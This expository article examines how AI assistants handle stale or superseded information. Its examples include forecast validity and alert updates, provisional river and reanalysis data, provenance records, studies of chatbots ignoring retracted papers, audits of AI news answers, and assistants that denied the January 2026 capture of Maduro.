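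The format of the label also matters. In one experiment, 21 participants used time labels to judge how delayed two radar images were and which was more recent. The labels gave a direct age, a clock time, or a time in UTC, the international standard time used in aviation. For the Bryan image, these might be "1 min", "21:45" and "03:45 UTC". The delays were short, medium or long. Participants were fastest and most accurate with the direct age at every delay. They were slowest with UTC at long delays, and their accuracy there was low. One would expect this, because a time of day requires a subtraction and UTC often requires a time zone conversion too.

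The experiment was small and tested how people read labels, not how they fly, so it can't show that a direct age leads to safer decisions. If a direct age is counted from the wrong moment, it leads pilots to the wrong conclusion faster. The age also has to keep updating. "Three minutes old" in a chat answer is wrong when the user rereads it an hour later, so written answers also need a date and time.

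### When forecasts and warnings expire

Unlike a radar image, which shows the past, a forecast or warning also applies to a future period, so it has a validity period as well as an issue time. The standard US airport forecast is valid for 24 or 30 hours, but forecasters issue a new one every six hours and amend it in between if necessary. A pilot who checks only that a 24-hour forecast hasn't expired could therefore be using one that is three issues out of date.

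"Expiry" can also mean different things. Garmin's displays give the same airport forecasts an expiry time of 60 minutes, far shorter than the validity period the forecasters set. An AI system that receives a field called "expires" has to know whether it marks when to stop using a stored copy or when the statement stops being true.

Storms can move a long way within a warning's validity interval, as a crash near Reliance, Tennessee, on May 7, 2023, shows. At 17:55, forecasters issued a thunderstorm warning for aircraft, called a Convective SIGMET, that was valid until 19:55. The crash happened at about 18:49, when the warning was 54 minutes old. The storms were moving at 35 knots, so at that speed they would have travelled about 31 nautical miles since the warning was issued. The warning included their speed and direction because they could move while it was still valid.

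The pilot had requested a weather briefing at 15:44 the previous day, about 24 hours before takeoff, and did not request another. That briefing could not have included the warning. The NTSB blamed the decision to continue into an area of forecast severe turbulence, along with excessive speed, and did not name radar delay as a factor.

The absence of a warning is weaker evidence of safety than a valid warning is of danger. At Saltville, forecasters issued a SIGMET for the area ten minutes after the crash. A system that had searched for warnings just beforehand could truthfully have reported that it found none for those storms, but it could not have truthfully reported that the sky was safe.

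### How one warning replaces another

The standards body OASIS publishes the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a message format for public warnings that has separate fields for four times. For example, a weather office might warn at 14:00 of a storm it expects at 16:00.

| CAP field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| sent | When the office issued the message | 14:00 |
| effective | When the information takes effect | 14:00 |
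| onset | When the office expects the storm to begin | 16:00 |
| expires | When the information in the message lapses | 18:00 |

In practice each value also includes the date and the time zone. Only "sent" is required. If "effective" is missing, the message takes effect at the sent time. If "expires" is missing, each recipient decides when to stop using the message.

The expiry time applies to the message, so the storm may continue after 18:00 and the office may need to send another warning. The US National Weather Service adds a separate field for the expected end of the event. Without it, a reader could think the danger will be over when the message expires.

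At 15:10 the office decides that the storm will arrive at 15:30. It sends a second message, of type "Update", whose "references" field contains the first message's sender, identifier and sent time. Software that holds both messages can then retire the earlier one without comparing their wording. If the storm dies out, the office sends a "Cancel" message that refers to the earlier warning in the same way. Neither step depends on similarity scores, which Yadav found unreliable for this purpose.

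However, each message refers only to earlier ones. The 14:00 message does not change when the office sends the update, so a copy saved at 14:05 still has an onset of 16:00 and an expiry of 18:00. An AI system that retrieves only this copy at 15:20 would tell someone that the storm is 40 minutes away, when the office now expects it in ten. The copy correctly records what the office said at 14:00, but to find out that the warning has been superseded, the system has to look for later messages that refer to it.

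## Scientific data: provisional values, versions and retractions

A scientific value can change after someone has copied it, so data services label early values as provisional, keep old versions and record where each value came from. This information helps readers of AI answers only if the system passes it on. Researchers have used retracted papers to test whether systems do this.

### Provisional values

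The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes river flows in near real time. A typical gauge measures the water's height, and software converts it into a flow using a relationship that hydrologists worked out from earlier measurements. If ice or a log jam holds the water back, the level rises although the flow does not, so the computed flow is too high. USGS's *Provisional Data Disclaimer* lists such blockages among the reasons for later changes to published values, along with algae, moving sediment and faulty equipment.

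New values are provisional until staff have reviewed them. USGS typically finalizes data about every 90 days, covering the previous 180 days, and does not consider them citable before then. According to its *Provisional Data Statement*, USGS releases the values early because people need timely information. Automatic checks hold back improbable readings, but a wrong value that looks plausible can get through.

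A value marked "provisional" still needs a date, because river flows measured ten minutes ago and four months ago can both have that label. The newest figure is also the one reviewers have checked least. Someone deciding whether to launch a canoe needs it anyway, but a historian writing about a flood should wait for the approved figure. An AI system therefore needs both the observation time and the status to choose a value and describe it properly.

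A link to the source may not help later readers either. According to USGS's *IV data availability statement*, the agency offers only the most recent 120 days of provisional data for some measurements. If an assistant cites one of these values, a reader who follows the link six months later won't find it.

The label can also disappear when someone downloads the data. ERA5 is a global record of past weather from ECMWF, a European forecasting centre. A preliminary version, ERA5T, covers dates up to five days before the present, and the final data follow two to three months later. Each release of final data overwrites the oldest preliminary month (waipangsze, 2023, *ERA5 ERA5T expver dimension issue*). The same request can therefore return different numbers in October and December.

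A field called "expver" distinguishes the versions, with 0005 for preliminary data and 0001 for final data. But according to ECMWF's documentation, the field was missing from files in netCDF, a common format, if a request returned only one kind of data. A scientist who downloaded only last week's weather therefore got a file with nothing to show that the data was preliminary.

This usually does no harm, because ECMWF considers it very unlikely that the final data will differ. However, ECMWF (2021) told users that preliminary data from September 1, 2021 onwards would not match the final version, and strongly recommended that anyone whose work the problem might affect download the data again. EMD (2021), a company that makes software for planning wind farms, found that wind speeds differed by more than 10 metres per second at individual moments, but monthly averages differed by only about 0.1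 metres per second. An assistant using the preliminary data could have given nearly the right average wind speed for October but a badly wrong speed for noon on October 12.

Provisional ERA5T data were revised again in 2024, after unrepresentative snow measurements in the Alps. EMD's *Important* (2024), a notice to customers, calls this the second such case since late 2019. ERA5T data are therefore much less likely to be revised than river gauge readings taken in icy weather, though both are labelled "provisional".

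### Citing data that change

If a service overwrites old values, nobody can repeat a study that used them. The Research Data Alliance, an international organization that promotes data sharing, has a method for citing data that change. The method starts with the database, which must keep earlier versions and record when each change became visible so that people can reproduce its earlier states (Research Data Alliance, 2025).

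Suppose that on February 5 a hydrologist queries such a database for the flow at one gauge at 08:00 on every day in January. The value for January 14 is 60 cubic metres per second. The database stores the query with the time it ran and gives it a permanent identifier that the hydrologist can cite. It also computes a checksum, a short code derived from the results that will almost certainly change if any value does. The Research Data Alliance requires storing the query but only recommends the checksum.

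On April 20 reviewers find that ice had raised the water level, and they lower the value for January 14 to 42. In May a reader follows the identifier. The database reruns the stored query on the data as they stood on February 5 and returns 60. The matching checksum confirms that these are the values the hydrologist used. The same query on the current data returns 42.

This works well for checking the hydrologist's calculations, but it could mislead an AI system because the identifier is designed to retrieve the old value. A system that followed it and verified the checksum would have strong evidence that the figure was 60 in February, but no evidence that 60 is still accepted. The system should also run the query on the current data and tell the reader if the results differ.

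Rauber (2023) points out that the stored queries also show which studies a change in the data affects. On April 20, the service could find every stored query that returned the value for January 14 and write to the people who ran them, whereas the public warnings described earlier require each recipient to look for updates. But the service can't contact someone who copied the 60 from the hydrologist's article, because that person never ran a query.

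### A provenance record for one figure

To trace the copied figure, a system needs a record of where it came from. *PROV-DM* (2013), a model from the web standards organization W3C, describes such records using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a dataset, a file or a single value. An activity takes place over time and uses, produces or changes entities. An agent is a person, organization or piece of software responsible for an activity or an entity.

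The table shows a record for the river flow, including an article that printed the figure on February 10.

| Subject | PROV relation | Object | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | used | Water height at 08:00 | January 14, 08:05 |
| Flow of 60 | wasGeneratedBy | Computation | January 14, 08:05 |
| Flow of 60 | wasAttributedTo | The gauge's operator | |
| Figure in the article | wasDerivedFrom | Flow of 60 | |
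| Flow of 42 | wasGeneratedBy | Review | April 20 |
| Flow of 42 | wasRevisionOf | Flow of 60 | |
| Flow of 60 | wasInvalidatedBy | Review | April 20 |

A program that starts from the article follows the derivation back to the flow of 60 and finds that the review invalidated it on April 20. It then searches for a revision of that value and finds 42. It does not need to compare the wording of two passages to do this.

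As with storm warnings, the newer record points to the older one, so a program whose copy dates from March will find nothing wrong. Nothing in the table invalidates the article's figure either, so someone has to decide whether the change matters to the article. If the article says only that the river was below its flood level of 200, that claim still holds.

The database listed the flow as 60 from January 14 to April 20, but those dates don't show how long the river stayed at that flow, which could have changed within the hour. The flow was observed at 08:00 on January 14, and the record includes that time only because it goes back to the measurement. If the record began with the article, its earliest date would be February 10.

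### Retractions as a test

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws it from the scientific record. In PROV's terms, this resembles an invalidation, sometimes accompanied by a revision. In 2018, for example, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a trial of the Mediterranean diet and published a corrected version. Retraction doesn't prove that a finding is false, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication, but readers should still know when an answer relies on a retracted paper.

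Retractions make a good test because the change is on public record. Crossref, a nonprofit that registers permanent identifiers (DOIs) for papers, accepts update notices from publishers. The record of each notice includes the DOI of the paper it concerns, so software can use that DOI to check for a notice.

Publishers don't report every retraction. Crossref's *Retraction Watch* reports that Crossref acquired a larger database in September 2023 from the group behind the news site Retraction Watch and made it public. Staff gather entries from sources such as publishers' websites and update the database every working day. Crossref has since added the entries to the interface that programs use to query its records, with a reference to details such as the reason for the retraction. The database covers corrections and expressions of concern less fully. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using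 material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that Retraction Watch cofounder Ivan Oransky avoids calling even its list of retractions comprehensive.

### What models know without searching

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections or had raised other concerns. In September 2024 the researchers gave each title and abstract to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without web search. They asked it 30 times to rate each paper's quality on the four-star scale the UK uses to assess university research.

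None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. For 73% of the papers, the average rating was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). The model's knowledge cutoff does not explain this, because only eight of the papers first drew serious concerns after that date.

The researchers had also mistakenly submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. These scored 1.01 and 1.13 stars. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the model could respond to a notice in the text it was given and failed to connect a paper's title and abstract with a notice elsewhere.

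The researchers then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the 610 answers described the claim as true, partly true or in line with research, and only seven described it outright as false. One claim the model accepted, about the earliest known species of cheetah, rested on a forged fossil and a paper retracted in 2012. Its answers were more cautious on some health topics, and they cast doubt on three claims about COVID-19 every time.

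The claims test is harder to interpret than the quality test because a claim from a retracted paper can still be true. But the quality test did not include a question about retraction, so the model could have had information about a retraction without mentioning it.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) therefore asked three models directly whether 161 of the same papers had been retracted. All had been, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. Anyone can download these models, and they ran without web access. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The explanations were often wrong even when the verdict was right. These were high-profile papers, so the models would probably do worse on obscure ones.

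The models rarely mistook ordinary papers for retracted ones. When they read the full text, they did so in 55 of roughly 49,000 usable answers. Three papers in that collection turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models recognized this in eight of nine attempts.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues asked 21 chatbots to identify the retracted papers in a list of 132. The list included 50 retracted and 50 intact papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. The rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's intact papers, compared with about 4.5% of the other people's. The chatbots seem to have relied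 partly on the author's reputation, which doesn't show whether a journal has retracted a particular paper.

### Tools that search the literature

A system that searches can look up a retraction that its model did not learn in training. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (May 2026), examined whether free tools do so. From June to September 2025, they tested the tools on the ten most cited retracted papers and five that journals had retracted shortly before May 23, 2025. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

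| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Paper included in overview or list without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

None of the three tools built for research, Consensus, ScienceOS and SciSpace, handled any paper correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several such tools rely on their own databases, which their owners don't regularly check against current retraction data. General chatbots can find news coverage, which is plentiful for a paper that thousands of scientists have cited.

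The score is strict, because one wrong answer out of five failed the paper, and a vague phrase such as "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. But the last question reveals that the paper is retracted. If an overview omits a paper, that is also weak evidence of care, since the tool may have selected other sources for unrelated reasons.

For *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote 93 questions, each asking which study had reached the conclusion of a particular retracted paper on stem cells. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, used retracted papers in 74 answers and recognized the retraction in 46. Grok 3 used them in 69 and recognized the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one, but this low count is misleading because it invented references in 82 answers.

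A research tool can quickly get better at avoiding retracted papers once it has data on retractions. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the tools mentioned the retractions. Consensus then began using several sources of retraction data, including Retraction Watch, and in August it cited five of the same papers.

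That improvement is consistent with Consensus's zero in the later test, because the tests rewarded different behaviour. A tool that removes retracted papers from its index stops citing them in overviews, but it may then be unable to tell someone who asks about one of them that the journal has retracted it. Labenbacher and colleagues accept exclusion or clear flagging for research tools, but think that general assistants should usually keep the papers and state their status, because people also ask about them for historical reasons. A tool would serve both kinds of question if it excluded retracted papers from ordinary searches but kept their status in the index.

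### Where the warning gets lost

*How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, by Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes small tests of research tools on a 2020 paper whose retraction drew little attention. Ai2 ScholarQA summarized the paper without a warning, although it had flagged a well-known retraction in an earlier test. Tay suspects that it detects retractions from what other papers write about the work, and no other paper had mentioned this one. Undermind, another research tool, missed the well-known retraction but caught the 2020 one, apparently because only the 2020 paper had "RETRACTED" in the title Undermind received.

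In other cases the system had the information but did not pass it on. The search page of the research tool scite marked the well-known paper as retracted, yet its assistant summarized the paper without mentioning the retraction. This is the same failure as leaving "06:00, Monday" out of the reservoir bulletin.

Retractions are harder to detect in uploaded files, since a PDF saved before a retraction contains no trace of it. Tay gave one to Google's NotebookLM, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three summarized it as if it hadn't been retracted. They did the same with a version that had "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages, unless Tay asked about the paper's status. Tay recommends that software extract the DOI from an uploaded file, look it up and warn the user if the paper has been retracted. Tay also recommends that the software add the warning to citations by a fixed rule, so that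 the model can't leave it out.

Developers have since replaced the models used in these tests, and current ones may do better. But the problem had not gone away by October 2026, the date of *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026). The paper describes a case in which ChatGPT, asked for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, recommended a paper as "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. One answer can't show how often this happens, but the retraction was more than nine years old, so it was certainly not too recent for the model to have information about it.

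A provenance record can't prevent this by itself. It can show that an answer came from a certain paper and that the journal later retracted it, but the software has to check the record and include what it finds in the answer. The check also has to happen when the user asks, or at least as often as the retraction data change. A system that checked a paper only when indexing it would miss every later retraction.

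*Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out research, proposes a score for the final answer:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

The denominator is set to one if there are no supporting citations. An answer with 40 supporting citations, one of them retracted and unflagged, scores 0.975. If the answer mentions the retraction, it scores 1. The score doesn't penalize neutral discussion of a retracted paper's history, so a system can't raise its score by omitting that discussion.

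*Dead Science Walking* acknowledges that retractions are so rare that a system citing broadly from the literature would often score about 0.998 without checking anything. Evaluators therefore need to ask questions that lead to retracted papers, like those in the stem-cell test. They would also have to confirm that the cited papers exist, or invented references would raise the score. An unflagged retracted paper also counts the same whether it supports a passing remark or the dose of a drug.

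## The broadcasters' audit of AI news answers

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how four AI assistants answered questions about the news, including the election of a pope. The election is on public record, so anyone can check whether an assistant's answer is up to date. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led the study with the BBC. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. It lists outdated information as one of the most common faults but doesn't give the number of outdated answers.

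### How the journalists rated the answers

The broadcasters tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They all asked the same 30 core questions, which came from audiences' searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some added questions about local stories. Before each question, the broadcasters told the assistant to use their own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

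The 271 journalists who rated the answers didn't know which assistant had written them. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sourcing, context and handling of opinions, and counted an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later developments didn't count against it.

The 45% comes from 2,709 answers to the core questions. The EBU's web page on the study gives a total of more than 3,000 answers, including 353 to local questions. The report also gives a lower figure, 37%, for the BBC's share of the test alone.

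The table shows how many core answers had a significant problem. The accuracy column comes from the report's raw counts and leaves out misquotations. With misquotations included, the overall share is 20%.

| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
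| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest significant errors of fact. Its poor sourcing explains most of the difference, since 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. The overall ranking therefore doesn't reliably show which assistant was most often out of date. But missing links make old information harder to spot, because the reader can't open the source and check its date.

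### No separate figure for outdated answers

The journalists had no category for outdated answers. The 20% includes invented quotations, misdescribed laws, wrong numbers and old information, and the EBU's web page groups "hallucinated and/or outdated information" together. The share of outdated answers could also be higher than 20%, because an old source can leave an answer without enough context. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked what NATO does, Copilot relied on a video from 2022 and an article from 2014. Rai said the answer would have been fine just after the 2022 meeting in the video, but three years later it lacked context about Ukraine.

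Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU concludes that assistants struggle with fast-moving stories. But 40% of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" also had a significant problem, and that question is hard because people disagree about the answer. "Who is the Pope?" was a much clearer test of whether the assistants were up to date. The report's lists of the six worst and six best questions don't include it, so its rate was presumably between 18% and 38%.

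### Pope Francis, vapes and a trial from 2006

Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. More than five weeks after Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as the current pope, for different reasons.

ChatGPT's answer to the Finnish broadcaster Yle looks like the result of a failed search. One of its two links led to the Wikipedia article about Yle, which didn't support the claim it was cited for. The instruction to use Yle's sources may have led the search to pages about Yle, leaving the model to answer from its training data. Gemini's answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS had no links, so it could have come from training data or from an old page.

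Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis, named him as the current pope and then gave the date of his death. The search had found a source that was up to date on his death, so the error arose when the model wrote the answer. Checking the finished text for contradictions would have caught this error but not the other two, because those answers did not contradict themselves.

Gemini's answer to the BBC described a change in the law as making it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the change actually banned their sale and supply. The information was up to date, but Gemini worded it wrongly, or possibly repeated a mistake in its source, so a date on the answer would not have helped.

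The third case is the clearest example of stale retrieval. The BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, and Copilot replied that "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford". Its source was a BBC article from 2006. Nothing suggests the article was wrong when it was published, but the search should not have returned it for a question about a present danger, and the model then kept the present tense. Copilot could have written that the BBC reported a trial in Oxford in 2006, which would have been accurate but of little use to someone worried about bird flu in 2025, so the search was the more serious fault.

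When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although the country had voted again in May 2025. Copilot may not have searched, or it may have found only older pages. Gemini told Radio France that Donald Trump might return to the presidency, while citing a White House page that showed he already had. Gemini had a good source but failed to use it, as happened with Copilot's answer about the Pope.

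An answer can also be out of date because it leaves something out, even if every sentence in it is true. When Rai asked Copilot about the effort to raise the *Bayesian*, a sunken yacht, the answer omitted the death of a diver almost a month earlier, which had delayed the work.

Immediately after the earthquake, a US Geological Survey model gave a 35% chance that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. About two months later, Perplexity was still giving Rai that range, with a note that the figures had not been officially confirmed. As with the "provisional" label on a river flow, readers can tell from the note that the number may change, but not that it dates from the first hours or days, when almost nobody had counted the dead.

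### Same-day news in 2026

The EBU tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, and both companies have since released much stronger models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web, five of them on newer models, with questions about that day's news. From February 9 to 22, 2026, the team, mostly from Stanford University, collected articles from six regional BBC services in six languages. The team used Gemini 3 Flash to turn them into 25 multiple-choice questions per service per day, which gave 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers from the six chatbots.

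Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% of the questions right. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 with 95.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok means little. But the scores show that good systems can find news only hours old. When the researchers turned off web search for the questions about the US and Canada, scores fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

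However, the test was unlikely to catch an answer like "Francis is the Pope". Every question gave the day's date, which people seldom type and a model otherwise lacks. The correct answer was also always among the five options. The wrong options were things like slightly altered numbers or the wrong speaker, so the answer that had been true the week before would often not have been among them. Suzgun and colleagues measured part of this effect by asking one day's questions both with and without options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the options were removed.

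Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the search had found nothing adequate, and in 32.7% the chatbot had used a page on the same subject with different details. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives the example of a question about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services.

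Only 27 errors, or 1.8%, went into the category for outdated information and confused timeframes. Suzgun and colleagues think this is too low, because many such errors went into the category for pages with different details instead. For example, some chatbots mistook an article's publication date for the date of the event. The 1.8% therefore can't be used to estimate how often these chatbots were out of date, even before allowing for the dates in the questions.

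The researchers also tested questions that contained a mistake, such as the wrong person or an incorrect timeline. One question, based on an article describing the nine victims of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, asked who the six survivors were. The chatbots could reply that they had too little information. Four systems that scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. GPT-5 had the lowest score and accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the mistakes but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

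People can ask questions with false premises because their own knowledge is out of date. In May 2025, someone who hadn't heard that Pope Francis had died the month before might have asked what he planned to do that summer. A good answer would start by correcting the premise. The experiment gives little reason to assume that chatbots would do this, but it can't show how often they would, because it used only 100 altered questions per system and did not look at outdated premises separately.

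### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, puts the same questions to leading chatbots every day. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 and covers ten weeks and 22 questions. Some are about simple facts, and others are about disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand.

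Unlike the EBU, Full Fact has a separate criterion for timeliness. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* says the criterion covers both whether an answer reflects current information and whether the model recognizes that its knowledge may be stale. The second part is important because a chatbot that can't find the latest figure can still tell the user so.

Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, which could mislead people about their rights or benefits. Several also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Both errors leave out when or where a statement is true. The problem the broadcasters saw in 2025 therefore persisted in the autumn of 2026, although 22 questions on British subjects can't show how common it is in general.

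Daily testing can show how long an error lasts. In an earlier trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months, and some chatbots corrected their answers within days, often citing Full Fact's own articles. This is good for users, but it makes the results harder to interpret because the testers had published the right answers themselves. The new benchmark could have the same problem, since Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers. If scores rise in the next report, the chatbots may have become better at keeping up with the news, or they may have found the published answers.

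### Comparing changed and unchanged facts

Neither the EBU nor the Stanford team compared facts that had recently changed with facts that had not. *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, from Search Engine World, a website for marketers, did make that comparison. In July 2026, its author asked 15 assistants 50 questions in both German and English. The answers to 44 of the questions had recently changed, and the other six questions were controls. On the changed facts, 242 of 1,320 answers, or about 18%, were outdated or wrong. The author gives the rate as one in six, but that includes the controls, which the assistants always got right.

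The comparison is a good idea, and the large gap probably reflects a real difference. The 18% is too rough to rely on because one person scored everything, there were only six controls, and the total includes answers that had never been true as well as outdated ones. Anyone can check the individual answers, though. Mistral's assistant gave €49, the 2024 price of Germany's monthly public transport pass, as the price "in 2026", when the pass cost €63.

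### Why audits of the same products disagree

Three months after the Stanford test, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a much worse result. Forum AI found that four leading chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or source selection in 90% of their answers about elections. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. This doesn't contradict the Stanford scores, because Forum AI failed an answer that fell short on any of the three criteria and tested a contested subject, while each Stanford question asked for one detail from one article.

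The choice and wording of questions can make a test easier or harder. The EBU had to settle its core questions well in advance, so few of the stories were still developing when the assistants answered, which probably made the test easier. The instruction to favour one broadcaster probably made it harder, as ChatGPT's link to the article about Yle suggests. Results also depend on which sites the assistants can read. The EBU's members let the assistants read their sites, whereas the BBC restricts AI companies' access. In the Stanford test, Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did, so they had to find the day's news elsewhere.

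The products also change faster than researchers can publish. By the time the EBU's report came out, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Such changes make it difficult to compare results over time. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers to the BBC with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, but the questions differed between the two rounds, and the BBC tested paid versions of several assistants in the first and free ones in the second. Some kinds of error persisted. In the first round, according to Tech.co's *Study*, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the UK's prime minister months after he had left office.

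An audit is therefore better at showing that a fault exists and where it arises than at showing how often today's users will encounter it. To measure how often assistants are out of date, researchers would need to ask about facts that changed at a known time, without giving the date or a list of options. They would also need to repeat the questions until the answers were up to date, and record the age of every page the assistants cited. Sudden events, such as the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, make it easy to find suitable facts.

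## The capture of Maduro: assistants that denied a current event

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas early on January 3, 2026. A little before 9 am Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked four AI assistants, "Why did the U.S. invade Venezuela and capture its leader Nicolás Maduro?" Two replied that it hadn't happened.

Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because most people use those. The fourth assistant was Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises "real-time answers to any question". Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the two denials at length.

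### Four answers to one question

| Assistant | Answer | Date attached | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The capture did not happen, and Maduro is still in power | None | The news reports are false |
| Perplexity | No credible report supports the premise, and Maduro is still president | "As of late 2025", for the presidency | Someone has checked recent reports and found nothing |
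| Claude | It had not happened by the model's knowledge cutoff; Claude then searched | The cutoff, then the present | The first statement can't settle the question, but the search can |
| Gemini | Answered correctly | The present | It happened |

ChatGPT's undated answer also attributed the confusion to "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation." That explanation gives readers a reason to distrust newspaper reports of the capture, which they could otherwise use to check the answer.

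In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University considers Perplexity's answer misleading but "technically accurate", because it dates its information to late 2025. That is too generous, since the answer opens with an undated statement that there had been no invasion, and its claim about credible reporting was false by 9 am. "Late 2025" also sounds recent on January 3, but even a report from December 31 could not show what happened three days later.

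Claude's first statement was true but not very useful, since nobody was asking about the period before its cutoff. It at least showed the reader why the answer might be wrong. If Claude had stopped there, the reader would have known to look elsewhere.

As with the outdated tax advice, though, a model's knowledge can end well before its stated cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with an official cutoff of December 2023, did no better than chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts up to the first quarter of 2023. If such a model answers that something had not happened "as of December 2023", its real knowledge of the subject may end two and a half years earlier.

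### Wrong on Saturday morning, right by Monday

Wired attributed the errors to knowledge cutoffs. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024, about 15 months before the capture. But when the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search.

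Searching costs money and makes the user wait, so assistants don't do it for every question. An automated step called routing first determines from the question and its context whether the model needs outside information. If routing doesn't trigger a search, the model answers from its training data. AI companies don't disclose exactly how routing works. This failure differs from Copilot's use of a 2006 article about a vaccine trial because the assistants may not have retrieved any page, and so may have had no publication date to show the reader.

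Two answers two days apart can't prove that routing was the cause. Slashdot readers reported correct answers from ChatGPT on the Saturday afternoon. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, also found the error gone after a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. Growing news coverage could also have corrected the answers. Separating these explanations would have required asking the question many times within the same hour, but none of them is consistent with the cutoff being the only cause.

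Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this led the system to use less computing power on the question, so the answer could have come from old data. If so, the filter works badly for true news that sounds incredible, because such news is the most likely to look like fraud and is also what people most need to check.

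### What makes an assistant search

*Look It Up* (2025) infers from companies' documentation that the model itself judges whether a search would improve its answer. This is hard for an out-of-date model to judge, because it has to use its old knowledge to decide whether that knowledge is too old.

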